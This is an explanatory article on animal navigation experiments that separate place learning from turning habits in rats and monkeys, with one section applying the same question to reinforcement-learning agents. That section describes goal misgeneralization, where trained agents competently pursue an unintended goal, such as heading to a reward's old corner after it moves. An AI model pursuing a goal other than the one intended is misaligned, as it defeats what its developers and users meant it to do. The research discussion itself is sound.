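# Animal navigation experiments that separate place goals from movement habits, and their use on reinforcement-learning agents

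## What these experiments are built to tell apart

Animal navigation experiments study how animals find their way to food, shelter or a nest. One group of these experiments, which grew out of the maze research of the 1930s and 1940s, tests what an animal has learned once it reliably reaches its goal. For example, an experimenter places a rat in a cross-shaped maze with four arms of equal length, closes the north arm and always starts the rat at the south end. The rat runs to the junction, turns left into the west arm and finds food at its end. After some days of practice, it makes no mistakes. Laboratories still use much the same layout. *Reversal Learning and Associative Memory Impairments in a BACHD Rat Model*, a study of rats bred to model Huntington's disease, used a maze with 50 cm arms, surrounded by a black curtain with landmarks on it.

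At least five accounts of what the rat has learned fit every one of those runs.

### Five accounts of one run

The rat may be using a *place strategy*, going to a fixed location by whatever movements that takes. Objects in the room define the location. For example, the food might be under the window and to the left of the radiator. Or the rat may be using a *direction strategy*, moving in a fixed compass direction relative to the surroundings (here west), wherever that leads.

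A rat using a *response strategy* repeats a body movement, here a left turn at the junction, wherever it leads. *Drugs Interfering with Muscarinic Acetylcholine Receptors and Their Effects on Place Navigation* gives the human example of a man who finds his bathroom in the dark by taking about four steps to the door, turning right and walking five more. If someone turns his bed around while he sleeps, the same steps take him into a wall.

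A *beacon* is a visible cue at or near the goal that the animal can approach directly. If the goal is in the west arm and a lamp stands behind it, the rat can run toward the lamp without knowing anything else about the room. Approaching a beacon is easy to mistake for place learning. In 1948 Blodgett and McCutchan ran rats in a plain room with a single landmark, a ten-inch reflective disc just outside the maze, and classed the rats that followed the disc as place learners. *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021), a historical review, objects that these rats may only have learned to run toward the disc. For this reason, later experimenters surrounded the maze with several objects.

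The last candidate is a stored vector. *Path integration* means keeping a running estimate of one's position relative to a start point by summing one's own movements. The raw material, according to *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence*, includes signals from the balance organs and the muscles and the flow of the visual scene. A rat that had done this on earlier runs could store the result, perhaps one meter north and one meter west of the start, and run it off again. It would need a sense of compass bearing but no knowledge of what surrounds the food. (Biologists call the version that points an animal back to its nest the *home vector*.)

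Papers use these terms differently. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* uses "response" for both heading for a visual cue and making a fixed body turn, which merges two of the five accounts.

Researchers also sort strategies by frame of reference. An *egocentric*, or body-centered, description gives positions and movements relative to the animal itself. An *allocentric*, or world-centered, description gives them relative to landmarks. *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2022) illustrates the contrast with "turn left, then go forward" against "go north, then turn west". A response strategy is egocentric, while place and direction strategies are both allocentric. The other two accounts are harder to classify. A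 rat can approach a lamp by keeping it straight ahead, which is egocentric, but the lamp also has a position in the room. A compass vector points in a world-centered direction, but its origin is wherever the rat set out. The two-way split is also too coarse because it groups place and direction strategies together, even though they can send a rat to opposite ends of a maze.

### Why more training cannot decide, and a probe can

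Suppose the rat makes another thousand runs from the south end. All five accounts lead to the west arm on each of them, so the probability of what the experimenter sees is the same whichever account is true:

P(west | place) = P(west | direction) = P(west | response) = P(west | beacon) = P(west | vector)

An observation that is equally likely under every hypothesis does not change the odds between them, no matter how many runs produce it.

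Extra training can make an animal's strategy harder to identify, because the strategy may change. The evidence comes from the *dual-solution task*, in which a place strategy and a response strategy work equally well during training and a later test separates them. In Packard and McGaugh's rat experiment, which *Easy Rider* (Etienne, Guthrie and colleagues, 2014) summarizes, there were more place learners than response learners after 7 days of training and the reverse after 14. Runs from the usual start look the same before and after such a switch.

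*The Analysis of Maze Learning* (1935), a textbook chapter, described the basic method of changing one sensory condition of a well-learned maze, keeping the rest the same, and observing whether the rat's performance changes. If it does, the condition mattered, but the result doesn't show what the rat was using it for. A *probe trial* is designed to distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior throughout training. The experimenter finds a change for which they predict different endpoints, makes that change once, usually with no food in the maze, and records where the animal goes.

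Three possible changes to the example maze show how this works. The experimenter could release the rat from the north end. Or she could slide the whole maze west by two arm lengths, leaving the lamp where it was, so that the *east* arm now ends where the food used to be. Or she could carry the lamp across to the east arm. In the last two cases the rat starts from the south end as usual. The predictions follow from the definitions alone:

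| Account | Rat starts at north end | Maze slides west | Lamp moves to east arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | west arm | east arm | west arm |
| Direction (west) | west arm | west arm | west arm |
| Response (left turn) | east arm | west arm | west arm |
| Beacon (lamp) | west arm | east arm | east arm |
| Stored vector | a point outside the maze | west arm | west arm |

No single column separates all five. The north start is the standard probe, but it isolates little besides the response strategy. Experimenters usually call a rat that returns to the west arm a "place learner", but unless another control rules it out, the rat may equally have been traveling west or approaching the lamp. A cross-shaped maze is a poor test of the vector account because no arm reaches the spot one arm length north and one west of the north end, so the prediction is unclear. Open ground is a better test. It also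 separates a vector from a bare direction, since a vector has a length and the animal should stop, or start searching, when it has run that distance.

The change should be made only once because the rat also learns from the probe. Food in one arm would teach it to prefer that arm. Leaving out the food leads to extinction, the decline of a learned behavior when its reward stops. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* gives the example of a rat that learned to run down a straight alley for food and stops running when the food is gone. After several unrewarded probes, the results would reflect how much the habit had faded as well as what the rat had originally learned. Testing all three changes therefore requires separate groups of rats with identical training, or retraining between probes. A few laboratories reward the probe. In *Melamine disrupts spatial reversal learning and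 learning strategy*, the rats were rewarded whichever arm they chose, which at least avoids favoring one arm.

Experimenters also have to rule out explanations they aren't trying to test. For example, a rat might recognize the correct path by the pattern of knotholes in the wood. Tolman's group considered this possibility in 1946 but set it aside because earlier work suggested that rats have trouble steering by cues inside a maze. Modern protocols guard against such cues. *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol* calls for arms that look identical and an ethanol wipe to remove odors after the experimenter turns the maze around. Everything outside the maze, including the experimenter, stays in the same place.

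A well-chosen probe can show whether an animal is returning to a place, repeating a turn or following a cue. Etienne and colleagues taught three rhesus monkeys to drive a motorized wheelchair through a dark maze of nine rooms, following lit panels to a water reward. For the probe, they changed the starting room and moved the last lit panel. In the central room, one door now led towards the old reward room, another matched the old turn, and a third led to the lit panel. (They call repeating the turn a "direction" strategy, which is a response strategy in the terms used above.) When training ended after three correct runs in a row, the monkeys showed no clear preference. When it ended after ten, they followed the panel in 78 percent of probes.

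Yet when the same team offered only the turn and the panel, the monkeys mostly repeated the turn, after both short and long training. They had favored the panel when a third option was also available. With three animals, this difference may be partly noise, but it is a reason to interpret probes cautiously. A probe shows which strategy governs behavior under one particular change. The animal may have learned several strategies, and which one it uses can depend on the other options available.

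### Hull and Tolman

Psychologists first designed these tests to settle a dispute about what learning is. Clark L. Hull held that it consists of stimulus-response habits. For example, the sight of a junction comes to trigger a left turn, and this habit grows stronger each time the turn leads to food and so reduces hunger. He advised readers to picture the animal as a self-maintaining robot, to keep purposes and expectations out of their explanations. But his theory allowed for more than fixed turns. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (1934), Hull proposed that a rat brings to the maze a large family of walking habits from its early life in open space, any of which could take it from the start to the goal. When one of these habits leads to food, the others are strengthened without practice. He thought they were linked by a fragment of the eating response, such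 as salivation, which comes to occur at the beginning of the run and acts there as a stimulus. From this he predicted that rats would favor blind alleys that point toward the food. So if a rat still heads for the right place when it starts from a different point, that is evidence against a simple turning habit, but much less clearly against Hull's whole theory.

Edward C. Tolman, at Berkeley, held that rats learn how things in their environment are related and form expectations about where food is. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, a memoir by one of his collaborators, credits him with being the first to see that purpose and knowledge must be open to experiment. The early versions of his theory did not make them so, as Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) conceded in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. If "this rat expects food at location L" means only that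 a hungry rat trained on path P will run down path P when it is back there, then an expectation differs from a stimulus-response habit only in terminology. They replaced this with a definition based on what the rat does when the trained path is blocked and others are open, so the definition itself describes a probe trial. (*Ambivalent Tolman* cautions that reading "expectation" and "purpose" here as terms of present-day cognitive psychology is anachronistic.) Also in 1946, his group ran the cross-maze comparison in which rats learned to go to a fixed place faster than they learned to repeat a turn, a result that other laboratories soon disputed.

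### The same question about trained agents

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. The software, called the *agent*, receives an observation of its environment at each time step, takes an action, and gets back a number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the trained function that turns the agent's observations into actions. A *feedforward* policy acts on the current observation alone, and a *recurrent* one also carries memory from earlier steps, which matters for any account that involves summing past movements. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of

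r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's simulated arena γ was 0.99, and the agent gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every step, which encouraged short routes.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's results show that success at a task does not by itself reveal a software agent's strategy, just as it does not reveal a rat's. Their agents had to reach either an unmarked fixed spot from random starting points or a visible cue that moved every ten trials. Agents that could only step forward or turn left or right learned both tasks, as did agents whose actions were all compass-based. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng equate an agent's strategy with the kind of action it uses, so they consider the turning agents' navigation egocentric. But under the definition given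 earlier, an agent that reaches one fixed spot from many different starts is following a place strategy, even if it can only turn and step forward.

Whether a rat has learned a place or a movement is a question that also applies to trained agents, and it becomes pressing when an agent meets conditions that its training did not include. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization, in which the policy acts incompetently, from *goal misgeneralization*, in which it competently advances a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

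*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines the distinction mathematically, using two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing a reward, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of the path if the agent is following fixed rules of behavior, averaged over the possible rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

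Langosco and colleagues checked this on sample paths in a small grid maze, starting from a case much like the rat's, with a fixed start and a fixed goal. Their calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths were goal-directed when they kept leading to the old goal location after the goal had moved. It gave 0.0674 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The diagnosis also doesn't single out one of the five accounts, because Langosco and colleagues count both "go to that location" and "move right" as goals an agent can wrongly acquire.

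Langosco and colleagues also trained some agents on mazes where the reward was always in the upper right corner, and others on game levels where it was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the reward, the agents generally kept heading for the corner or the end. Such an agent might be going to a place, traveling in a direction, repeating a movement or approaching something visible, such as the end wall. As with the rat, the training record is not enough to tell which.

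## Place and response groups in Tolman's cross-shaped maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published their cross-maze comparison in 1946, in the same series as their shortcut experiment. They gave two groups of rats different problems in the same maze and compared how quickly each group learned its own, rather than relying on a probe trial.

### Two problems in one maze

A rat started each trial in one of two opposite arms, for example the north or the south, and food was in the west or east arm. For the place group, the food was always in the same arm. If that was the west arm, a rat had to turn right when it started in the north and left when it started in the south. For the response group, the food was in the west arm when the rat started in the north and in the east arm when it started in the south, so a right turn always led to food.

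The strategy that worked for one group would not reliably find food in the other. A rat in the response group that always ran to the west arm would find food only when it started from the north, which is half the time if both starts are equally common. A rat in the place group that always turned right would also find food from only one of the two starts.

Tolman and his colleagues trained each rat until it made ten errorless runs in a row. Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, reports that every rat in the place group met this criterion, but only three of the eight rats in the response group, which had to repeat the same turn, met it within 72 trials. A rat choosing at random would have about a 3 percent chance of making ten errorless runs in a row somewhere in 72 trials, so it is unlikely that all three succeeded by luck rather than by learning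 the turn.

Psychologists at the time assumed that what an animal learns faster is more natural to it. Tolman's group therefore concluded that a tendency to head for the goal is simpler and more primitive than a tendency to turn right.

But the response group could also have been slower if rats learn turns well but tend to return to where they last found food. This tendency would help in the place task but cause an error in the response task every time the start changes, because the food has moved to the other side. A later experiment by Chang and Gold, described in *Place vs. Response Learning*, fits this explanation. Rats learned the response task more slowly when the experimenters added objects around the maze. Extra objects shouldn't matter to a rat whose only difficulty is learning a turn, but they would matter if they strengthened a competing memory of the place. In 1949, Blodgett and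 two colleagues raised a different objection, that the place group had always run in the same compass direction from the junction.

### Training that either strategy can solve

Learning speed shows which problem is easier for rats, while the dual-solution task measures whether a rat adopts a place or a response strategy when both would work. Tolman's former doctoral student Hugh Blodgett introduced the task with McCutchan in 1948. Their rats always started from one arm and always found food in another.

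For the probe, Blodgett and McCutchan moved the reflective disc, the only landmark in the room, to the opposite side and released the rat from its usual arm. A rat that had been locating the food by the disc should now choose the opposite arm, while a rat that had learned a turn should repeat it. Most of the rats repeated the turn. Blodgett and McCutchan concluded that the response disposition was stronger under their conditions, which contradicted the result from Berkeley.

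Besides the chance that some rats treated the disc as a beacon, this probe doesn't show why a rat went to its usual arm. The rat may have been repeating a turn, or it may have been navigating by a cue in the room that the experimenters had overlooked, such as a sound or a draft, and that stayed in place when the disc moved.

Later experimenters left the room's objects in place and moved the rat instead, releasing it from the arm opposite its usual start. Accounts differ on who did this first. *Place vs. Response Learning* presents the opposite start as a later improvement on Blodgett and McCutchan's task, but *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* (Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor, 2018) traces it to a 1947 paper by Tolman's group.

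The table gives the predictions for a rat that has always started in the north and found food in the west, and so habitually turns right. For mazes with a disc, the predictions apply if the disc stood on the west side during training.

| Trial | Place strategy | Response strategy | Approach to the disc as a beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: north start | west arm | west arm | west arm |
| 1948 probe: north start, disc moved to the east side | east arm if the disc defined the place, otherwise west arm | west arm | east arm |
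| Later probe: south start, everything else unmoved | west arm | east arm | west arm |

Only the later probe sets the response strategy apart from both of the others.

### What tips rats one way or the other

Laboratories ran these tasks throughout the 1950s and kept getting conflicting results, with some experiments showing an advantage for place learning and others for response learning. Researchers gradually realized that the outcome depended on how the experiment was run.

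Tolman had partly expected this. In 1948 he distinguished broad cognitive maps, which let an animal reach the goal from a new starting point, from narrow "strip maps", which cover little more than the trained route. A rat with a strip map would behave much like one that had learned a turn. He listed four conditions that he thought produce strip maps: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too much repetition of the trained path, and excessive motivation or frustration. *Place vs. Response Learning* points out that this list covers most of the factors later experiments identified.

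The results depend partly on the room. When there is plenty to see beyond the maze, rats usually learn the place task faster than the response task, and most return to the place in dual-solution probes. In a bare room, both results tend to reverse. This largely explains why Blodgett and McCutchan, who used one disc in a plain room, got different results from Tolman.

Lighting and the position of the maze also seem to matter. In a pilot experiment, Kosaki and colleagues placed the maze in the middle of a large room under bright, even light and found no sign of a place strategy in normal rats, even after minimal training. For one of their main experiments, they therefore moved the maze close to one wall, put desk lamps in two corners, and added posters, a television monitor and a curtain extending about an eighth of the way around. In this arrangement, rats with intact brains mostly chose the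 place. In another experiment, with the maze near the center of the room and even light from above, rats had no clear preference after a similar amount of training. This is not a controlled comparison, because one of the two sets of rats had undergone surgery and spent time in a water maze, but the difference is in the expected direction.

The time between trials also affects learning. Rats learn the place task faster when trials are about 30 seconds apart than when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart, but they learn the response task faster with the longer interval. Running trials close together therefore favours place learning.

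Stress favors the response strategy. Rats that have been restrained or exposed to the smell of a predator learn the response task faster and repeat the turn more often in dual-solution probes. A tone that the rats have learned to associate with shock can have the same effect. Stress may work mainly by weakening place learning, so that rats rely on the response strategy instead. *Place vs. Response Learning* supports this explanation with experiments in which anxiety-causing drugs made rats worse at the place task, while similar doses made them better at the response task.

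The sex of the animals may also matter, but the evidence is inconsistent. In some studies, female rats favored the place strategy when their estrogen was high and the response strategy when it was low. Other studies found no preference in females at any point in the estrous cycle.

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor response learners. He argued that a rat in a maze uses every relevant cue, and that the weight of each class of cues depends on how much relevant stimulation it provides and how good the animal's senses are. If an experimenter hides the window and the radiator behind a plain curtain, the rat loses most of the cues that mark the place of the food, but a right turn feels the same as before. As Restle's account predicts, rats then rely more on the response strategy. Restle thought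 that further attempts to prove that rats are naturally one or the other would be fruitless, and few people made any in the following decade.

### Overtraining, and two strategies in one rat

With longer training, rats in a dual-solution task tend to switch from going to the same place to making the same turn, as two groups of experimenters had reported by 1964. Restle's principle doesn't by itself explain the switch, since the cues stay the same throughout training. One possible explanation comes from Hull's theory. If a habit grows stronger with every reward, it will be weak at first, and something else will guide the animal until the habit is strong enough to take over.

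As the habit grows, the rat might lose its knowledge of the place, or might keep it and stop acting on it. In either case, it would behave the same way in an ordinary probe. Packard and McGaugh distinguished these possibilities in 1996 by temporarily shutting down parts of the brain.

They trained rats to run from a fixed start to a fixed food arm, with 28 trials before a first probe from the opposite start and another 28 before a second. Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* gives the schedule as seven days of training before each probe. Shortly before each probe, the experimenters infused fluid into either the hippocampus, which earlier work had linked to memory for places, or the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain that earlier work had linked to habits. The fluid was either lidocaine, an anesthetic that temporarily silences the surrounding tissue,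 or an inactive control solution.

| Infusion | First probe (day 8) | Second probe (day 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Control solution in either structure | mostly place | mostly response |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | place choices blocked | response choices unaffected |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | place choices unaffected | mostly place |

The bottom-right result is the most informative. By day 16, rats given the control solution mostly repeated the turn, but when lidocaine silenced the caudate nucleus, rats went to the place where the food had been. They could not have learned this place during the probe, which was a single run. So they still knew where the food was after more than two weeks, even though this knowledge no longer normally determined which way they went.

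An experiment that used no drugs supports the same conclusion. *Place versus response learning revisited* describes rats trained on a radial maze (a maze whose arms spread out from a central platform like spokes) in a task that both place and response learning could solve. The experimenters then rearranged the maze to test each kind of learning separately, and the well-trained rats did well on both tests. This result is hard to explain with theories in which cues compete, so that learning about one cue leaves less to learn about the others.

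Packard also showed that the timing of the switch can be changed. In an experiment published in 1999, he infused glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to excite one another, into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus after some of the early training sessions. Rats that received salt solution instead behaved as usual, making mostly place choices on day 8 and mostly response choices on day 16. Rats given glutamate in the hippocampus made mostly place choices on both days, while those given it in the caudate nucleus made mostly response choices on both days. All of these rats had the same training in the same maze, so an experimenter cannot predict which strategy a rat will use from the number of training trials alone.

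A rat that chooses the familiar arm is not necessarily using hippocampal place memory. *The impact of fornix lesions in rats on spatial learning tasks* reports that rats with damage to the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibers that connects the hippocampus with other regions, learned a cross-maze task as quickly as rats with an intact fornix. The experimenters called it a "place/direction" task. The rats may have been heading in a fixed direction, which may depend less on the fornix.

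The timing of the switch varies considerably between laboratories. Packard and McGaugh's rats still favored the place after 28 trials, but Yin and Knowlton, cited by Kosaki and colleagues, found no majority for the place after the same number. Chang and Gold, in an experiment described by Whyte, gave six rats a probe after every 20 trials. Five of the six chose the place on the first probe, but most chose the response from the second probe, at 40 trials, onward. With only six rats, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about one time in five, so the first result means little alone. There is also some evidence that rats can be kept from switching, since in one study the shift to response did not appear when the rats had to work on a separate short-term memory problem throughout training.

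In water mazes, rats often don't show the usual shift from a place strategy to a response strategy. A water plus-maze has the same four arms, but the rat swims to a platform hidden just below the surface instead of running to food. Some experimenters have found no initial preference. Several more recent studies found the opposite order, with rats relying on the response strategy first and shifting to the place strategy after further training. *Place vs. Response Learning* suggests that the stress of swimming partly explains the early response choices. That is plausible given the other findings on stress, but stress could explain the later shift as well only if it faded as the rats got used to the water. Whyte trained 33 rats to make a fixed turn in a water T-maze and gave them probes after 16 and 64 trials. Place choices were less common than response or direction choices.

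The pattern "place first, response later" describes many experiments with food rewards on dry land, but it may not carry over to other tasks.

### Is a response strategy a habit?

Psychologists often call the response strategy a habit. In the study of learning, a habit is a behavior that does not depend on how much the animal currently values the outcome, a stricter meaning than the everyday one of something done regularly. An animal performs a *goal-directed action*, by contrast, because it expects a certain outcome and wants it.

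The distinction between place and response strategies is separate from the distinction between goal-directed behavior and habit. A rat might turn right at the junction because it expects a right turn to bring food, which would be a goal-directed use of a response strategy. If the sight of the window and the radiator drew a rat to the west arm whether or not it wanted anything there, its place strategy would be a habit. Experiments have to determine whether response strategies are in fact habits.

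The standard test is *outcome devaluation*. A rat first learns to press a lever for a certain kind of food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes that food less attractive, either by pairing it with illness or by letting the rat eat as much of it as it likes. Then the rat gets access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produces any food. If the rat presses less than it otherwise would, it must be using what it knows about the outcome and how little it now wants that food. If it presses just as much, the pressing is a habit.

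Withholding the food during the test is essential. If the rat pressed the lever and got food it no longer liked, the unpleasant result could weaken the habit directly. The rat would then press less even if it had no expectations.

Kosaki and colleagues combined this test with the probe from the opposite start. They closed off five arms of an eight-arm maze to make a T and trained each rat to run from a fixed start to a fixed correct arm, which varied between rats, for chocolate-flavored sugar pellets. Of 32 rats, seven failed to learn the task within 52 trials, and the experimenters dropped another after a mistake in its training. The remaining 24 needed about 38 trials on average.

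Each rat then took two probes on separate days, with a retraining session in between. Before one probe it could eat the chocolate pellets freely for an hour. Before the other it had an hour with its ordinary food. A rat is less hungry after either meal, but only the first makes it tired of the pellets in particular, so a difference between the two probes should come from the value of the pellets rather than from hunger. Half the rats had the pellet meal first. The results were:

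| Meal before the probe | Place arm | Response arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food (pellets keep their value) | 14 rats | 10 rats |
| Chocolate pellets (pellets lose value) | 6 rats | 18 rats |

If every rat chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur more than half the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 6 about 2 percent of the time. The same 24 rats took both probes, so at least eight must have gone to the place after ordinary food and repeated the turn after pellets.

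Kosaki and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the rats had learned both strategies, and that only the place strategy depends on the value of the food. In their view, a rat that no longer wants the pellets has no reason to go to the place, so it makes its habitual turn instead.

Kosaki and colleagues also consider a simpler possible explanation, that the rats knew where the pellets had been and avoided that arm because they no longer wanted pellets. In a maze with two choices, avoiding the place arm and repeating the turn lead to the same arm. They give two arguments against this explanation. If all the rats had been relying on their knowledge of the place, they should have shown a much stronger preference for it after ordinary food. And rats that didn't want the pellets should have taken longer to choose, but their average times were similar (11.7 seconds after pellets and 9.8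 after ordinary food). Neither argument is decisive, because the first rules out only the case in which every rat was using a place strategy, and the times varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a modest delay.

Their second experiment provides better evidence. To get a group that relied almost entirely on the response strategy, the experimenters destroyed the hippocampus in 12 rats, which they compared with 10 that had been through surgery without brain damage. Training rats on a pure response task would also have produced such a group, but these tasks take longer to learn, and long training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Lesions avoid that problem but could cause another if rats without a hippocampus were unable to keep track of what food is worth to them. However, Corbit and Balleine had already found that such rats still respond to devaluation.

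The rats with lesions mostly repeated the turn, whichever food they had eaten beforehand, and eating pellets did not slow them down, as one would expect from a habit. The rats with intact brains mostly went to the place, also regardless of the meal, but they took longer to get there after eating pellets. Their choice counts against the simpler explanation of the first experiment, that devaluation made rats avoid the place where the pellets had been, because they should then have gone to the other arm.

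Devaluation changed which arm intact rats chose in the first experiment, but only how quickly they ran in the second. Kosaki and colleagues suggest that this is because the room in the second experiment had more cues, so the rats had barely developed a response strategy they could switch to when they lost interest in the pellets. They still went to the usual place, but more slowly. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. The groups were also small, and the difference between them in how devaluation affected speed fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

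Other research suggests that the amount of training may matter as much as the type of strategy. Sage and Knowlton trained rats to enter the lit arms of a radial maze, a form of beacon approach. Early in training, devaluing the food made the rats slower but no less accurate. After extended training, it affected neither speed nor accuracy. Approaching a light therefore seems to begin as a goal-directed action and later become a habit. Kosaki and colleagues' rats repeated the turn despite devaluation after only moderate training, which suggests that turning becomes habitual sooner, or is perhaps habitual from the start. Kosaki and colleagues did not track the strategy over time, so their results can't show which is true.

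One study in mice appears to contradict them. De Leonibus and colleagues trained mice extensively in a dual-solution T-maze and devalued the food by pairing it with illness. Devaluation did not change the mice's choices when they started from the usual arm. But when they started from the opposite arm, fewer of them repeated the turn, as though the response strategy did depend on the food's value. Kosaki and colleagues point to a difference in procedure. The pairings with illness took place over six days while normal maze training continued, so the mice repeatedly came across the devalued food at the end of their run. This could have punished the turn directly, which a devaluation test is supposed to prevent. Devaluing the food only outside the maze, in mice with equally long training, would test this explanation.

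## Moving the maze or the pool: place against direction

Most of the "place" choices described so far, including those of Packard and McGaugh's rats on day 8, could equally have been runs in a fixed compass direction. The experimenter has to move the maze to tell which they were, because releasing rats from more arms of the same maze can't distinguish the two.

### Why a fixed maze cannot separate the two

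Suppose the junction is at (0, 0), each arm is one unit long, and the food is at the end of the west arm, at (−1, 0). A rat with a place strategy goes to (−1, 0), while a rat with a direction strategy goes one unit west of the junction, wherever the junction is.

| Junction | Start | Place strategy ends at | Direction strategy ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | south end, (0, −1) | (−1, 0), west arm | (−1, 0), west arm |
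| (0, 0) | north end, (0, 1) | (−1, 0), west arm | (−1, 0), west arm |
| (−2, 0) | south end, (−2, −1) | (−1, 0), east arm | (−3, 0), west arm |

Suppose the food was at point f, the junction is at j, and d is one arm length in the learned direction. A place strategy leads to f, and a direction strategy leads to j + d. Changing the start arm affects neither endpoint, but moving the junction changes j + d while f stays the same. The table uses a shift of two arm lengths so that the food's old location is again at the end of an arm.

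An experimenter could also use this shift to train the rat, alternating the maze between the two positions while always starting the rat at the south end and putting the food at (−1, 0). The rat would have to turn left in one position and right in the other. If it always went west, or always turned left, it would find food on only half the trials. To reward direction alone, the experimenter could always put the food in the west arm and start the rat from the south in one position and from the north in the other, so that both the correct turn and the food's location in the room would vary.

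### Training rats in a maze that moves

In 1949, Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews shifted and rotated a T-maze between trials. Hamilton, Akers and colleagues explain in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task* that some rats could reliably find food only by making a particular turn, others only by heading in a particular compass direction, and one group only by going to a fixed place in the room. The place-only group made the most errors, while groups that could rely on a single turn or direction made the fewest. For other groups, two or three of these strategies worked together, but according to Whyte, adding a constant place to a constant turn or direction did not help. Blodgett and his colleagues concluded that place contributes almost nothing in a T-maze and that direction could explain Tolman's result.

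Skinner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2003, in a T-maze and in an open field. They trained rats to a criterion of 18 correct choices in 20 trials, which most of the place group never reached. Skinner's team suspected that these rats might not have noticed they were starting from somewhere new, because the view from a maze is much the same after a sideways shift. A rat that didn't notice the shift would have no reason to change its turn, even if it could learn places.

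Rats learned the place problem as fast as the turn and direction problems when the experimenters rotated the maze between trials instead of shifting it. They also did well when the start points were farther apart and the experimenters carried them there from the holding cage by routes of different lengths.

Whyte found the same contrast in a water T-maze with clear walls. Rats had up to 136 trials to reach the 18-in-20 criterion. Only one of eight rats in the place group reached it when the maze shifted sideways between trials, but all eight did when the maze rotated by 90 degrees.

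Success with a rotating maze doesn't prove that a rat has learned where the food is in the room, because the rat starts out facing a different way in each position. It could instead learn a pair of rules, such as "if heading north, turn right" and "if heading east, turn left". Shifting the maze sideways keeps the initial heading the same, so these rules don't work and the rat has to recognize where it is starting from. A thesis by Peckford supports the idea that heading and location are separate kinds of information for a rat. When the experimenter darkened the room just before putting rats in the maze, rats that had to respond to the start point's orientation still performed well, but rats that had to respond to its location did not. Rats brought into a room that was already dark did badly at both tasks, so they apparently needed to see the room first to orient themselves.

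Whyte's probes of 33 rats trained to make a fixed turn show how easily an experimenter can mistake direction for place. Each rat took one of four kinds of probe twice. The table shows how many rats chose each arm first.

| Change for the probe | Strategies in conflict | After 16 trials | After 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze shifted sideways | place against turn and direction | 4 to 4 | 0 to 8 |
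| Maze shifted and rotated 90° | place against turn | 1 to 8 | 0 to 9 |
| Start from the opposite side | place and direction against turn | 2 to 6 | 7 to 1 |
| Maze shifted, start from the opposite side | direction against place and turn | 2 to 6 | 4 to 4 |

On the usual probe from the opposite start, seven of the eight rats would have counted as place learners after 64 trials. Yet when only place was set against the turn, all nine rats chose the turn. If the groups were otherwise alike, direction must account for most of the difference. In some water-maze studies, rats that seemed to shift from a turn to a place may therefore have shifted from a turn to a direction.

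The rats' first choices did not always match where they spent more time. In the sideways-shift group, half the rats entered the place arm first on the early probe, but all eight spent more of the minute in the other arm. In the last group, first choices were evenly split after 64 trials, but the rats spent more time in the arm that matched the direction.

### The Morris water task

A T-maze offers only two arms, so it can't show how precisely a rat knows a location. The *Morris water task*, which Richard Morris introduced in 1981, lets the animal swim anywhere. The experimenter fills a circular pool with cool water clouded with paint and hides a small platform just below the surface. The platform stays in place while the rat starts from different points around the edge. At first the rat swims about until it bumps into the platform, but with practice it heads there in a nearly straight line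 from any start. In a probe trial, the experimenter removes the platform and records where the rat searches.

Since the start varies, no fixed sequence of turns can work. The platform is invisible, so the rat can't use it as a beacon. Researchers therefore widely adopted the task as a measure of place learning. But *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation* points out that swimming to a place and swimming in a direction can look identical here too.

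Hamilton and three colleagues separated place from direction in 2007 by moving the pool before the probe. The pool was 1.5 m across, and they moved it 75 cm, half its width. Suppose the pool's center starts at 0 cm on an east-west line, with the walls at −75 and 75 and the platform at 37.5, in the eastern half. After a shift to the east, the center is at 75 and the walls are at 0 and 150. The platform's old place in the room, which Hamilton and colleagues call the absolute location, is still at 37.5, but this is now in the western half of the pool. The matching spot in the pool, which they call the relative location, has moved to 112.5. For the probe, they released the rat from the northernmost or southernmost point of the pool, which is equally far from both locations.

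In the 2007 experiments, rats swam to the relative location and kept searching there, whether they had 8 training trials or 36. They may have needed more practice to learn the place in the room, so the first experiment of 2008 gave each of 16 rats 240 training trials, about six times the usual number. The rats swam 12 times a day for 20 days, from four starting points, with the pool and platform always in the same position. At the end of every fifth day, after 60, 120, 180 and 240 trials, they took a 30-second probe. The experimenters moved the pool 75 cm before each probe for eight rats and left it in place for the other eight.

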